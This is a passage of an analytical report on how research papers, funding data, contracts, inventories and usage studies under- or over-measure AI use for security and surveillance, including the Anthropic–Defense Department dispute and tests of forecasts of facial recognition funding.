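A system can count as deployed even if it is switched off nearly all the time. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026), the Croydon pilot was the first to use fixed cameras, mounted on street furniture instead of a van. If the 35 minutes in the title refers to time when the system was running, the pilot's 173 arrests imply about 100 hours of use in six months, or roughly 2% of the time. The cameras would then have scanned about 4,700 faces an hour.

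Live scans also can't simply be added to searches of stored photographs. When an American police officer submits a picture to the FBI's facial recognition system, the software returns a ranked list of similar faces from its database. That is one search for one person, but it compares the picture with photographs of many people unconnected to the case, so an analyst could count either one person or everyone in the database as affected.

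### How much one entry can cover

Two systems can each count as one entry in an inventory but differ in scale. Until July 2026, Homeland Security's inventory included "FLIR 280 HD", a Coast Guard tool that detected people in distress in the water. London's live facial recognition isn't in any American inventory, but under OMB's definition it could also be a single entry, because all the cameras serve one purpose.

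The Coast Guard's entry doesn't include the number of people the tool detected. Even if it detected 1,000 in a year, which is probably too high for a system the department listed as a pilot, police facial recognition would account for more than 99.9% of the people detected or scanned by the two systems. In an inventory of just these two entries, it would make up only 50% of the systems. Both use cameras to find people, and Homeland Security labelled the Coast Guard tool high-impact, so an analyst couldn't tell even from that label which of the two affects more people.

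The American inventory can't be weighted in this way, because OMB doesn't ask agencies how many people a system affects or how often staff use it. It asks only for other details, such as who supplied the system, when it started operating and whether it uses personal information. If OMB also asked how many people or records each system processed in the past year, analysts could calculate shares by scale. Agencies could answer in broad ranges, such as "under 1,000" or "over a million", where an exact figure would reveal too much about an investigation.

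## How much spending and use do the records miss?

Research papers, funding databases, contracts and inventories all depend on somebody recording that a system involves AI and what it is for. Security agencies can use AI without creating such a record. They can use a general-purpose model in ways its contract doesn't name, get AI for almost nothing, pay for it from a secret budget, receive it inside another product or build it themselves. In 2025, investors also put so much money into AI with no fixed use that security's true share of private AI investment could have been anywhere from about 4% to 46%.

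### What a contract for Claude doesn't reveal

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the purpose was to integrate and optimise AI capabilities across the Department. That description is broad enough to cover software for running payrolls or for choosing targets. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. Together the four could be worth up to $800 million, nearly as much as the $810 million that Stanford HAI found in all federal AI contracts and similar agreements in 2024. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because Stanford HAI counted money the government had committed to spend, while the $800 million is the most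 it could spend under the four agreements.

Anthropic has described the military's uses of Claude only in general terms. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) All four uses are security AI in the broad sense, but "intelligence analysis" could mean summarising foreign newspapers or following particular people. The scale of use is also uncertain. *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, a web post quoting the company's legal complaint, describes Claude as reportedly the Department's most widely used frontier model.

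Anthropic couldn't have given a full breakdown, because both sides in the court case accept that it can't directly see how the Department uses Claude. The version for national security customers records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores. Its usage policy let the Department analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those limits.

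The two prohibitions led to a public dispute. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March the Department confirmed that it had designated the company a supply chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defence contracts.

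None of these statements shows that the Department used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or planned to. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in such surveillance, which he called illegal, according to the radio station WFMD. But Amodei objected partly to surveillance that may be legal. The government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. An official might therefore classify work that Amodei would call mass surveillance as lawful intelligence analysis.

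In August the district court ruled that the government's response was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. The case is about how the government treated a supplier, so the public is unlikely to learn much from the outcome about what the Department does with Claude.

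The contract's wording matters more to an analyst than who wins. A contract with the two prohibitions at least rules out some surveillance on paper, while one for "any lawful use" could involve anything from no surveillance to only surveillance. An analyst counting security AI in the broad sense could include the whole agreement, up to $200 million. The correct figure for surveillance AI in the narrow sense could be anywhere from zero to $200 million.

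### Low prices, bundles, secret budgets and in-house systems

Spending is a poor measure of use when the price is close to zero. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. OpenAI had just offered ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 each for a year. If a hundred agencies accepted, recorded spending would be $100, regardless of how many were police or border agencies or how often their staff used it. When an offer like this ends, recorded spending can jump even if use doesn't change.

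Anthropic again offered a low price when its relationship with the Department of War broke down. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, promised to supply the Department and other security agencies "at nominal cost" while they moved to another provider. The Department cancelled its contracts but required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An analyst who treats the cancellation as the end of military use could therefore date that end up to six months too early.

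Many agencies get AI as part of another product or service. The Defense Department has used the government version of Claude since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Federal contractors also sell the government products that contain Claude or that they built with it. The contract for such a product may name only the platform or describe it as cloud computing. Similarly, ICE bought ImmigrationOS in 2025 through an older Palantir order. Purchase records can also miss face matching that police add to cameras they bought years earlier as ordinary equipment.

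The largest hidden amounts may be in secret budgets. US intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, but the government publishes little more than a total for its National Intelligence Program, for which it requested about $82 billion in fiscal 2026. If 1% of that were for AI, it would be $820 million, slightly more than Stanford HAI's total for 2024. The real percentage could easily be several times higher or lower. Fonteneau and colleagues note that detailed figures on AI investment are even scarcer for defence and security than for other sectors.

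An agency that builds its own AI system may not sign an AI contract, and much of the cost is the pay of soldiers or civil servants, which doesn't appear in procurement records. The US Army's AI Integration Center developed a chatbot called CamoGPT, and in 2025 Army staff used it to search training materials for references to diversity programmes. The Army had built CamoGPT as a general assistant, so even a complete list of the Army's AI systems might not have mentioned this use. Chinese police forces can build similar tools from DeepSeek's free models.

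Some of this hidden AI is civilian. A veterans' hospital, for example, can also get a chatbot for $1, receive AI inside other software or write its own. But secret budgets mostly pay for intelligence and defence, so government records probably understate security's share. The missing civilian uses make that error smaller.

### How large could the security share be?

Even without knowing what the hidden AI is for, an analyst can set limits on the share. Suppose that a fraction *s* of AI investment has a security label and a fraction *u* has no identifiable use. If a fraction *x* of the unidentified money is really for security, then

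true share = *s* + *x* × *u*

Nobody knows *x*, but it is between 0 and 1, so the true share is between *s* and *s* + *u*.

In 2025 about 4.4% of private AI investment went to companies labelled as cybersecurity, defence or drones, and 41.6% went to the category for infrastructure, models, research and governance. The limits are therefore 4.4% and 46.0%:

| Security's share of the infrastructure and models category | Security's share of all private AI investment |
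|---|---|
| 0% | 4.4% |
| 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 25% | 14.8% |
| 50% | 25.2% |
| 100% | 46.0% |

The second row excludes infrastructure and models from the total. This amounts to assuming that security uses make up the same share of that category as of the rest of the market.

The upper limit isn't a realistic estimate, because it assumes that all the money investors gave OpenAI and its competitors was for security uses. But the funding data don't rule out a share of 10% or 15%.

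The calculation assumes that the labels are correct, that no company has two of them and that no other category includes any security uses. None of this is quite true, but a fuller formula allows for such errors:

true share = *p* × *s* + *x* × *u* + *q* × (1 − *s* − *u*)

Here *p* is the fraction of the labelled money that is really for security, and *q* is the fraction of the money in all other categories that is really for security. If *p* is 80% and *q* is 5%, the range becomes roughly 6% to 48%.

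Another 10.3% of the investment doesn't appear under any of the 25 labels that Stanford HAI publishes. Counting all of that as unidentified too would raise the upper limit in the simple calculation from 46% to 56%.

Surveillance AI in the narrow sense has no label of its own, and the lower limit for its share is close to zero. Counting only Flock Safety's funding gives 0.08%.

### What would narrow the range?

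Information about a few companies would help most, because they raise so much of the money. The OECD found that the five largest deals of 2025 came to nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of all AI venture capital. OpenAI's $40 billion round equals 11.6% of private AI investment in Stanford HAI's data. If that money is in the infrastructure and models category, and OpenAI could show that security accounts for no more than a tenth of its business, the upper limit on security's share would fall from 46% to about 35.5%.

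Revenue gives a rough idea of what such a disclosure might show. Anthropic's agreement with the Defense Department was worth at most $100 million a year on average, about 0.5% of the $19 billion at which Stanford HAI puts the company's annualised revenue by early 2026. That percentage leaves out whatever security agencies pay for Claude through Anthropic's partners, and revenue understates use when the price is nominal. Even so, the comparison suggests the true share is much closer to the bottom of the range than to the top.

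Quid could help with the rest by giving each company a second label for its main customers, such as police forces, armies, hospitals or shops. It could also publish what falls outside the 25 areas, which would reduce the uncertainty by up to ten percentage points without new research into how people use AI.

### Money outside venture capital

These limits apply only to private investment. Stanford HAI also publishes a wider total of $581.7 billion for 2025, which adds acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. The $15.1 billion under the three security labels is 2.6% of that total. Stanford HAI doesn't divide the additional $237 billion by focus area. If all of it counts as unidentified, along with infrastructure and models, the upper limit is 68% of the wider total.

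Companies and governments also pay for AI out of their ordinary budgets. Fonteneau and colleagues estimated this spending for the European Union in 2023. They took official totals, such as spending on software or computer specialists' pay, and multiplied each by the estimated share that concerns AI. They based those shares on patents, university courses and workforce statistics. Their main estimate is €257 billion, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. Skills account for 41% of it, data and equipment for 37%, and research and development for 13%.

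The OECD puts the top of that range at 2.4 times worldwide AI venture capital in 2023, but it seems to have divided euros by dollars. At that year's average exchange rate of about $1.08 to the euro, the ratio is closer to 2.6. Even the bottom of the range is about 1.9 times worldwide AI venture capital.

These figures are experimental, and an earlier estimate was far lower. AI Watch, a European Commission project, put the EU's AI investment in 2020 at €12.7 billion to €16 billion, up 20% to 28% from the year before. Three more years of growth at 28% would have brought the total to about €34 billion at most. Most of the gap between €34 billion and €257 billion must come from differences in method.

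The OECD paper sorts the money by what it buys, such as training or equipment, not by what the AI is for, so the whole €257 billion would count as unidentified in a calculation of the security share. Venture capital data have the most detailed labels but cover only a small part of AI investment, and the security share of the rest could be quite different.

### What AI companies publish about use

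AI companies can analyse what people ask their models to do, and none of these databases contains that evidence. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published large usage studies. OpenAI's study of consumer ChatGPT accounts found that more than three-quarters of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. Anthropic's study covered a million conversations on its own chat service and a million exchanges with business customers who connect to Claude directly, and found that programming was the most common use.

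The studies exclude the customers most relevant to surveillance and security. OpenAI's study left out accounts sold to organisations. Anthropic's sample didn't include people who use Claude through another company's platform, which is how the Defense Department accessed it.

Their categories are also a poor fit for measuring surveillance and security use. If a police officer asked a chatbot to summarise a suspect's messages, the conversation would probably count as writing. An engineer's use of Claude to build software for a camera network would count as programming.

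The method for setting upper and lower limits on security's share of investment also works for its share of use. Suppose a company's study covers 70% of its use and finds that 1% of that is for security. Security's share of all the company's use is then at least 0.7% but could be as high as 30.7%. A larger sample of the same customers would barely narrow this range, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 30% that the study leaves out.

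A table of the company's computing by type of customer (police, intelligence agencies, armed forces and everyone else) would be more informative, and the company could compile it without reading any prompts. Cloud companies that resell its models would have to contribute their own figures. If a model runs on a classified network, probably only the agency using it could measure its use.

### AI-written text in government documents

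Researchers outside government can look for indirect traces of AI instead. In a 2026 pilot study, Atkinson and O'Bryan looked for signs of language models in documents that the American and Chinese governments publish. They recall a precedent from 1954, when the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to work out that lithium was the fuel in the new hydrogen bomb.

The researchers collected 3,068 documents from four American and six Chinese sources. The documents date from 2021, before chatbots were widely used, and from 2024 to April 2026. A commercial program called Pangram split each document into short passages and classified each passage as AI-written or not. The researchers then averaged the fraction flagged as AI-written across each source's documents.

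In 2021 the scores were close to zero everywhere, so the program rarely mistakes these agencies' ordinary style for AI. By 2026 the average was 7% for the Chinese sources and 5% for the American ones, with 95% confidence intervals of 2% to 12% and 1% to 11%. Four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. The scores the researchers highlight are these:

| Source | Documents from 2026 | Text flagged as AI | 95% interval |
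|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator | 100 | 13% | 7–19% |
| Chinese science ministry | 42 | 11% | 2–21% |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 10% | 4–17% |
| News from DARPA, the US military's research agency | 13 | 8% | 0–20% |

The White House science office and AI-related notices in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, showed no sign of AI writing.

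Some of these samples are tiny. DARPA's 8% amounts to one AI-written news item out of 13. Detectors can also miss deliberately disguised text, and there is little independent evidence of how well Pangram works in Chinese. Pangram helped fund the study, though the 2021 scores are a reasonable check on false alarms.

The method works even for agencies exempt from the federal inventory, including the Defense Department. But it detects AI use only in writing. A police force could scan millions of faces a year and still score zero, because face matching produces no prose. The method may also count AI use outside government systems. *Military Review*, for example, publishes essays by officers and defence researchers, who may have used a chatbot at home. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest treating a rising score as a reason to search an agency's purchases or interview its staff.

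## Can these data forecast where AI will be used?

Governments and researchers who want to prevent misuse of AI need to know where it will be used in a few years, as well as where it is used now. Economists make forecasts using leading indicators, which are measures that tend to change before the thing being forecast. Building permits, for example, usually rise before house construction does. Research papers, patents, funding and contracts all come before some uses of AI, so they might work as leading indicators too. So far, though, forecasts of facial recognition funding have been far too high, and even one-year forecasts from funding labels are often wrong by a factor of two.

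### What a leading indicator needs

A useful indicator must keep the same meaning from the time a forecast is made to the date it covers. Funding labels often change meaning over that period. The OECD advises caution even in comparing versions of its own data, because the algorithm that identifies AI-related concepts may change over time.

Analysts also need to know how long the data take to appear. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing, so an invention filed in January 2027 will become public in July 2028. This delay is long, but analysts can plan for it. They can also correct for a delay that is short and regular. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much new funding will facial recognition companies raise* (2020), the funding database Crunchbase had historically recorded 80% of new funding within 30 days. An analyst could estimate the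 final total by dividing the total recorded after 30 days by 0.8.

Irregular revisions are harder to handle. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) put private AI investment in 2022 at $91.9 billion. Two years later, Stanford HAI put the 2022 figure at $113.0 billion, 23% more, and explained that Quid keeps adding companies to its database, which can raise the figures for past years.

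The indicator should also have predicted AI use in data that weren't used to find the pattern, because with dozens of possible indicators, a few will match past events by chance. Finally, the figures shouldn't depend on whether a government or company currently wants to publish them.

The table gives rough ratings on these points:

| Source | Delay | Stable definition | Link to later use | Protection from politics |
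|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Weeks to months | Good | Poor | Good |
| Patents | About 18 months after filing | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Venture funding labels | A month for most deals, longer for others | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| US federal contracts | Days, or 90 days for defence | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| European tenders | About a month after signing | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Chinese procurement notices | Days, if officials publish them | Fair | Fair | Poor |
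| Lists of export deals | A year or more | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| US use case inventory | Up to a year | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Police counts of faces scanned | Weeks to months | Good | Good | Fair |

Data that measure AI use more directly tend to give less warning of it. A count of scanned faces measures use directly, but it is available only once the cameras are running. Research papers can appear ten years earlier, when it is still unclear who will use the method or whether anyone will. Contracts are a reasonable compromise because an agency usually buys a system before using it, but they give only months of warning.

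### Testing a forecast from 2019

In 2019 the AI Index put facial recognition's share of private AI investment at 6.0%. A forecaster who expected that share to stay the same, and who knew in advance that private AI investment would total $344.7 billion in 2025, would have forecast $20.7 billion for facial recognition. Nobody can check that forecast against a published figure, because by then facial recognition was no longer a listed category.

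The forecast can be checked for 2022, however, because Stanford HAI still listed facial recognition that year. A constant share would have meant $5.5 billion, but the actual figure was $0.07 billion, or 0.08% of the total. The forecast was already nearly 80 times too high before the label was dropped, and dropping it only made the error harder to see.

A change in how Quid calculated the total explains little of this. The 2019 edition counted companies that had received more than $400,000, while later editions count only those that had received more than $1.5 million. Later editions also give higher totals for the same years, and Stanford HAI now puts private AI investment at $43.1 billion for 2018 and $58.2 billion for 2019. Against those totals, the $4.7 billion that facial recognition companies raised between January 2018 and October 2019 would be about 5.1% instead of 6.0%. With that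 lower share, the forecast for 2025 would have been $17.7 billion, only $3 billion lower.

The fall in Chinese investment doesn't explain it either. China's share of private AI investment was still about 15% in 2022, half what it had been in the year to July 2019. But almost none of the $13.4 billion that Chinese AI companies raised in 2022 was labeled facial recognition. Nearly all of the $0.07 billion with that label went to American companies.

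Some of the money had probably moved to other labels. Stanford HAI's list of the largest public share offerings of 2022 includes Beijing Deep Glint, a Chinese company known for facial recognition, but gives its focus areas as "Cybersecurity, Data Protection" and "Music, Video Content". If Quid labelled private companies in the same way, the $0.07 billion is too low. But the list also shows that a company could have several labels in 2022, which should have made it easier for a facial recognition company to be counted under facial recognition.

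Other figures suggest that these labels were unreliable. The same edition lists two deals of $1.5 billion each under "drones", one by Anduril and one by Uali, an Argentine company. But its total for drones is only $1.88 billion, so at least one of those deals can't be fully included.

Crunchbase, a separate database, also shows low funding. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, companies that Crunchbase classed as facial recognition raised less than $200 million in the second half of 2020. Even if that total missed a fifth of the money, the true figure would be below $250 million, equivalent to less than $500 million a year. Quid's figures for 2018 and 2019 imply about $2.6 billion a year. The two databases don't cover the same companies, but both suggest that new private investment in facial recognition fell sharply within a few years.

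Use of facial recognition didn't fall when venture funding for it collapsed. London's police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, and their pace increased in 2026. Mature technology can spread without much new venture capital because established suppliers don't depend on it. A forecaster who predicted the collapse in funding and concluded that police would use facial recognition less would have been wrong about London.

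### Autonomous vehicles and other categories

Facial recognition might be a special case, since sanctions and bad publicity gave its makers reason to describe themselves differently. Autonomous vehicles faced much less of this pressure, and their label survived. They were the largest category in the 2019 edition but only the ninth largest in 2025:

| Period | Autonomous vehicles ($ billion) | Share | Facial recognition ($ billion) | Share |
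|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 to October 2019 | 7.7 | 9.9% | 4.7 | 6.0% |
| 2022 | 1.34 | 1.5% | 0.07 | 0.08% |
| 2024 | 9.43 | 6.3% | Not listed | – |
| 2025 | 7.94 | 2.3% | Not listed | – |

A forecast that held the 2019 share constant would have predicted $34.1 billion of investment in autonomous vehicles in 2025, more than four times the actual amount. Investment in autonomous vehicles was still higher in 2025 than in 2018 and 2019, when it averaged about $4.2 billion a year. Their share fell because investment in other kinds of AI grew much faster, especially in AI models and infrastructure. Without that category, autonomous vehicles' share in 2025 would have been 3.9%.

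The boom in AI models can't explain the low share in 2022, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. The share had quadrupled by 2024, partly because a few companies raise most of the money. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, raised $5.6 billion in 2024, equal to more than half of that year's total for autonomous vehicles.

The OECD found a similar change in Preqin's data. Mobility and autonomous vehicle companies attracted more venture capital than any other AI industry from 2012 to 2022. They raised $147.4 billion, 94% of which went to American and Chinese companies. IT infrastructure and hosting has led since about 2023, so the loss of first place doesn't depend on Quid's labels.

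Investment also poorly predicted the use of autonomous vehicles. In 2019, when they had the largest share of investment, driverless taxis were barely available to the public. By spring 2025 their share was much smaller, but Waymo alone was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Investors in 2019 may have been right about the technology but several years early. A forecaster who looked only at the falling share would have missed the growth in use.

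Forecasts over a single year should be easier. Fifteen focus areas kept essentially the same name between Stanford HAI's 2025 and 2026 editions, so an analyst can use their shares in 2024 to predict the amounts for 2025. Even with the correct 2025 total, the prediction is wrong by more than a factor of two for seven of the fifteen. The median error is a factor of 1.7. Here are some of the results:

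| Focus area | Predicted for 2025 ($ billion) | Actual ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| Drones | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 21.6 | 7.9 |
| Internet of things | 1.9 | 14.6 |
| AI infrastructure, models and research | 85.2 | 143.2 |

The prediction for cybersecurity is almost exact, but that may be luck, since cybersecurity's share was 5.9% in 2022, more than twice its share in 2024. The errors also mix real changes in investment with changes in how Quid sorts companies. Both matter equally for predicting the published figures, but only the real changes matter for predicting where AI will be used, and the published data don't separate the two.

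### What market research firms predict

Market research firms sell forecasts of how much customers will spend on a product. Spending by customers is closer to use than venture funding is, so accurate forecasts of this kind would be valuable. Two recent ones start from very different estimates of the present:

| | MarketsandMarkets | Dhapte |
|---|---|---|
| Market | AI in video surveillance | AI in surveillance |
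| Size in 2024 | $3.90 billion | $15.03 billion |
| Size in 2025 | $4.74 billion | $16.63 billion |
| Last forecast | $12.46 billion in 2030 | $45.67 billion in 2035 |
| Growth per year | 21.3% | 10.63% |
| Largest region | Asia Pacific | North America |

The figures come from MarketsandMarkets' *AI in Video Surveillance Market Size, Share and Trends, 2025-2030* (2024) and Dhapte's *AI in Surveillance Market Research Report* (2025), published by Market Research Future. Dhapte's estimate for 2024 is nearly four times as large as MarketsandMarkets', partly because it covers more products, including access control and intrusion detection. But MarketsandMarkets' estimate also includes things that few people would call surveillance, such as smoke detection, traffic flow analysis and industrial temperature monitoring.

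The difference in scope might also explain why the two firms disagree about the largest region. Dhapte's report is also internally inconsistent, giving annual growth as 10.63% in its summary but "over 20%" in its discussion of technology. At 20% a year, the market would grow from the same starting point to about $103 billion in 2035 instead of $46 billion.

Such forecasts are hard to check even after their date has passed. In December 2024 MarketsandMarkets forecast sales of $4.74 billion for 2025. Dhapte's estimate for that year is 3.5 times as high, but this doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because the two firms measure different markets. No official statistics cover either market. A later estimate from MarketsandMarkets would be a fairer comparison, but the firm would be checking its own forecast and could also have changed its definition.

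These forecasts also can't show whether surveillance will take up a larger share of AI. Sales that grow by 21% a year will more than double in four years, but their share will shrink if the rest of the AI market grows faster. Private AI investment more than doubled in 2025 alone, although this doesn't prove that surveillance's share is falling, because investment is different from sales.

Before using one of these reports, a buyer should ask for the firm's forecasts from five years ago, the definitions it used then, and its current estimates under those definitions. Without that record, the decimal place in "21.3%" gives a misleading impression of accuracy.

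### How well have people and trend lines done?

CSET tested forecasts of several measures related to AI and security in a project called Foretell. Volunteers, mostly graduate students, gave probabilities for future values of published statistics. The researchers compared the volunteers' average forecast with a projection that extended the past trend.

CSET's *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results* covers the first 16 measures with known outcomes. Some statistics vary much more than others, so the researchers divided each error by the size of the projection's 95% confidence interval. For trade between the United States and China in 2020, the trend projection was $635 billion, the crowd's forecast was $510 billion and the actual value was $560 billion. The confidence interval was $151 billion, so the crowd's error was 50/151, or 0.33, while the projection's was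 75/151, or 0.50.

Across all 16 measures, the crowd's average error was 0.34 and the projection's was about 0.55. The crowd was more accurate on eight measures and the projection on three, with five ties. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen more than a fifth of the time. Another version of the analysis, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Crowd performance analysis*, has the projection more accurate on only two measures, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Some questions stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters might have seen part of the answer.

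The crowd did much worse on the subjects most relevant to surveillance and security. Four of its biggest errors concerned Defense Department spending on AI or the prominence of facial recognition. The crowd expected the Department's AI spending to rise above its trend, but it fell below. It expected funding for facial recognition companies, and media controversy about the technology, to continue on trend, but both dropped.

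One of these misses was on the Crunchbase question, which asked how much facial recognition companies would raise between July and December 2020. It drew forecasts from 65 people. When the question closed on 7 December, more than five months into the period, the crowd gave a probability of only 6% to the correct answer, less than $200 million, and 75% to totals of $500 million or more.

Researchers often grade such forecasts with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the outcome (1 for the range that turned out to be right and 0 for the others). Lower scores are better. The crowd scored 1.11. Someone who knew nothing and gave each of the five ranges a 20% chance would have scored 0.80.

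Neither the crowd nor the pre-2020 trend predicted surveillance funding well once the pandemic had begun and many American cities and companies were restricting facial recognition. Forecasters most need help at such turning points. Still, one bad forecast doesn't show that people can't predict this funding.

Broader predictions from the same project seem to have held up better. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) described three possible situations in 2025 in *Future Indices* and used the crowd's early forecasts to judge which was most likely. The two they favoured both involved rising tension between the United States and China and more Defense Department investment in AI. In one of these, the AI industry would boom and fall into deep conflict with the Department. That is close to what happened, although the dispute over Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons reached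 a crisis in early 2026. The match could be luck, since there were only three situations to choose from. Still, the crowd was right about the general direction of defence spending over five years, even though it was wrong about the first year.

### What papers and patents might predict

Whittlestone and Clark make the best case for watching research. They argue that the AI systems that will affect society most will emerge from capabilities researchers are working on now. They also cite "scaling laws", which describe how AI models perform better with more data and computing power, as a sign that some progress is predictable. For example, governments could have followed progress in computer vision long before companies like Clearview AI put face matching on the market.

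This argument is about what AI will be able to do, which is easier to forecast than how much people will use it. The number of papers on recognising the same person on different cameras roughly quadrupled between 2015 and 2019. A government that followed this research would have had good reason to expect better tracking of pedestrians, but it couldn't have worked out from the number of papers how many cities would buy the software, or what share of all AI those purchases would account for.

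Whittlestone and Clark's paper is a proposal and doesn't measure how accurate such warnings would be. To test whether papers and patents predict government purchases, an analyst could take perhaps 30 computer vision tasks, record the growth in papers and patents on each one up to 2015, and then count government contracts for each from 2016 to 2025. The analyst would use half of the tasks to build a model and the other half to check whether it predicts purchases better than a simple rule, such as assuming that agencies will keep buying what they already buy.

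The analyst would have to choose the tasks using only information from 2015. A list made today would favour tasks that later became important, such as face matching, and leave out ones that looked promising but never came into use. Papers would then seem to predict use much better than they do.

### Are narrow patterns easier to forecast?

A forecaster could look for specific events that lead to purchases instead of predicting surveillance's share of all AI. The best-studied example comes from Chinese data, which show that police bought more AI in the quarter after local unrest. A pattern like this doesn't depend on how much money goes to chatbots or medical AI. It also plays out over a few months, and Page and colleagues point out that forecasts are most accurate over short periods. If unrest does cause the purchases, the pattern might continue even after the labels in a funding database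 change.

But a cause can still be a weak predictor. In the Chinese study, an increase in unrest of one standard deviation led to an increase in purchases of about 0.20 standard deviations. If unrest is the only predictor, knowing about it would reduce the typical forecast error by only about 2%, since √(1 − 0.20²) ≈ 0.98. Even with the study's highest estimate, 0.38, the error would fall by less than 8%.

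The pattern could be more useful for ranking places than for predicting amounts. An organisation that can investigate only ten cities could choose those with the most recent unrest and would probably find somewhat more new purchases than in ten random cities. The researchers' finding that some governments import more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest might similarly help rank countries, but its statistical significance is borderline.

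All this evidence concerns one family of technology and one period, mostly before 2021, when Chinese police were building camera networks under national programmes with deadlines. A police force that already has cameras everywhere may respond to a protest by updating its software or using a free language model, without signing a new contract. The link between unrest and purchases could then disappear even if the link between unrest and surveillance grew stronger.

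Researchers could partly test this with the data they already have. They could estimate the effect of unrest using purchases up to 2017, predict each prefecture's purchases for 2018 and 2019, and check whether the errors are smaller than those from assuming that each prefecture repeats its purchases from the year before. Smaller errors would show that the relationship between unrest and purchases was stable for those two years, but not that it still holds.

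Budgets may be a better early sign of AI purchases than unrest. Congress greatly increased ICE's funding in July 2025, and in 2026 the agency placed large new orders with Palantir and Babel Street. This is one agency over one year, and ICE was already a Palantir customer. But legislatures publish budgets before agencies spend the money, and agencies can't buy much without it. Analysts could check how often AI purchases followed past budget increases at many police and border agencies.

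### How to write a question that can be settled

Forecasters can learn from their mistakes only if everyone agrees afterwards on what happened. The question "Will AI surveillance grow?" is too vague for that, because someone who counts papers and someone who counts cameras could reach opposite answers.

The Crunchbase question was much better. It named the database, used that database's own list of facial recognition companies, gave exact dates, excluded deals entered more than 30 days late, and offered five ranges as answers. It still had small flaws. A total of exactly $200 million would have fit none of the ranges, and exactly $500 million would have fit two. The lowest range ran from zero to $200 million, so the published result doesn't show whether funding had merely fallen or almost stopped.

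Another question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative was about negative news coverage of facial recognition. An article counted if it contained the words "facial recognition" and the news database Nexis gave it a sentiment score below zero. This rule is clear, but Nexis calculates the score with a machine-learning model. If the company updated the model, the answer could change even if the articles didn't. A well-written question should state what happens if the source changes.

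These two questions follow that advice:

| | American government AI | Police facial recognition in London |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What share of entries in the 2026 federal AI inventory will concern law enforcement? | How many faces will the Metropolitan Police scan with live facial recognition in 2027? |
| Source | OMB's combined public file, as it stands on 30 June 2027 | The force's own published deployment records, as they stand on 31 March 2028 |
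| Definition | Entries whose listed topic is law enforcement, divided by all entries, including those with no topic | All faces scanned by fixed and mobile cameras, with repeat scans counted each time and searches of stored photographs excluded |
| Ranges | Under 6%; 6% to under 8%; 8% to under 10%; 10% to under 12%; 12% or more | Under 3 million; 3 to under 5 million; 5 to under 8 million; 8 to under 12 million; 12 million or more |
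| Recent value | 7.9% in 2025 | About 5.1 million a year at the pace of early 2026 |
| If the source fails | Cancel the question if OMB drops the topic or publishes no file | Cancel the question if the force stops publishing the number of faces |

The American question measures a share, so another agency's reporting can change the answer, as NASA's new research entries did in the 2025 inventory. A companion question that leaves out NASA would show whether its reporting had changed the share again. The London question has no denominator, so it avoids this problem but can't show whether surveillance is growing faster than other uses of AI.

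No single question can show how the whole mix of AI applications will change, so Page and colleagues propose combining many small ones. The result depends on how much weight each question gets. In their example, an index of tension between the United States and China rises from 0.6 to 0.8 when trade counts for half of it and Chinese military flights near Japan for a tenth. Forecasters should therefore publish their weights before the answers are known.

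They should also record a simple forecast for comparison, such as no change from the recent value. If an indicator based on patents, funding or unrest can't beat that forecast over several years of questions, it isn't yet useful for predicting where AI will be used.
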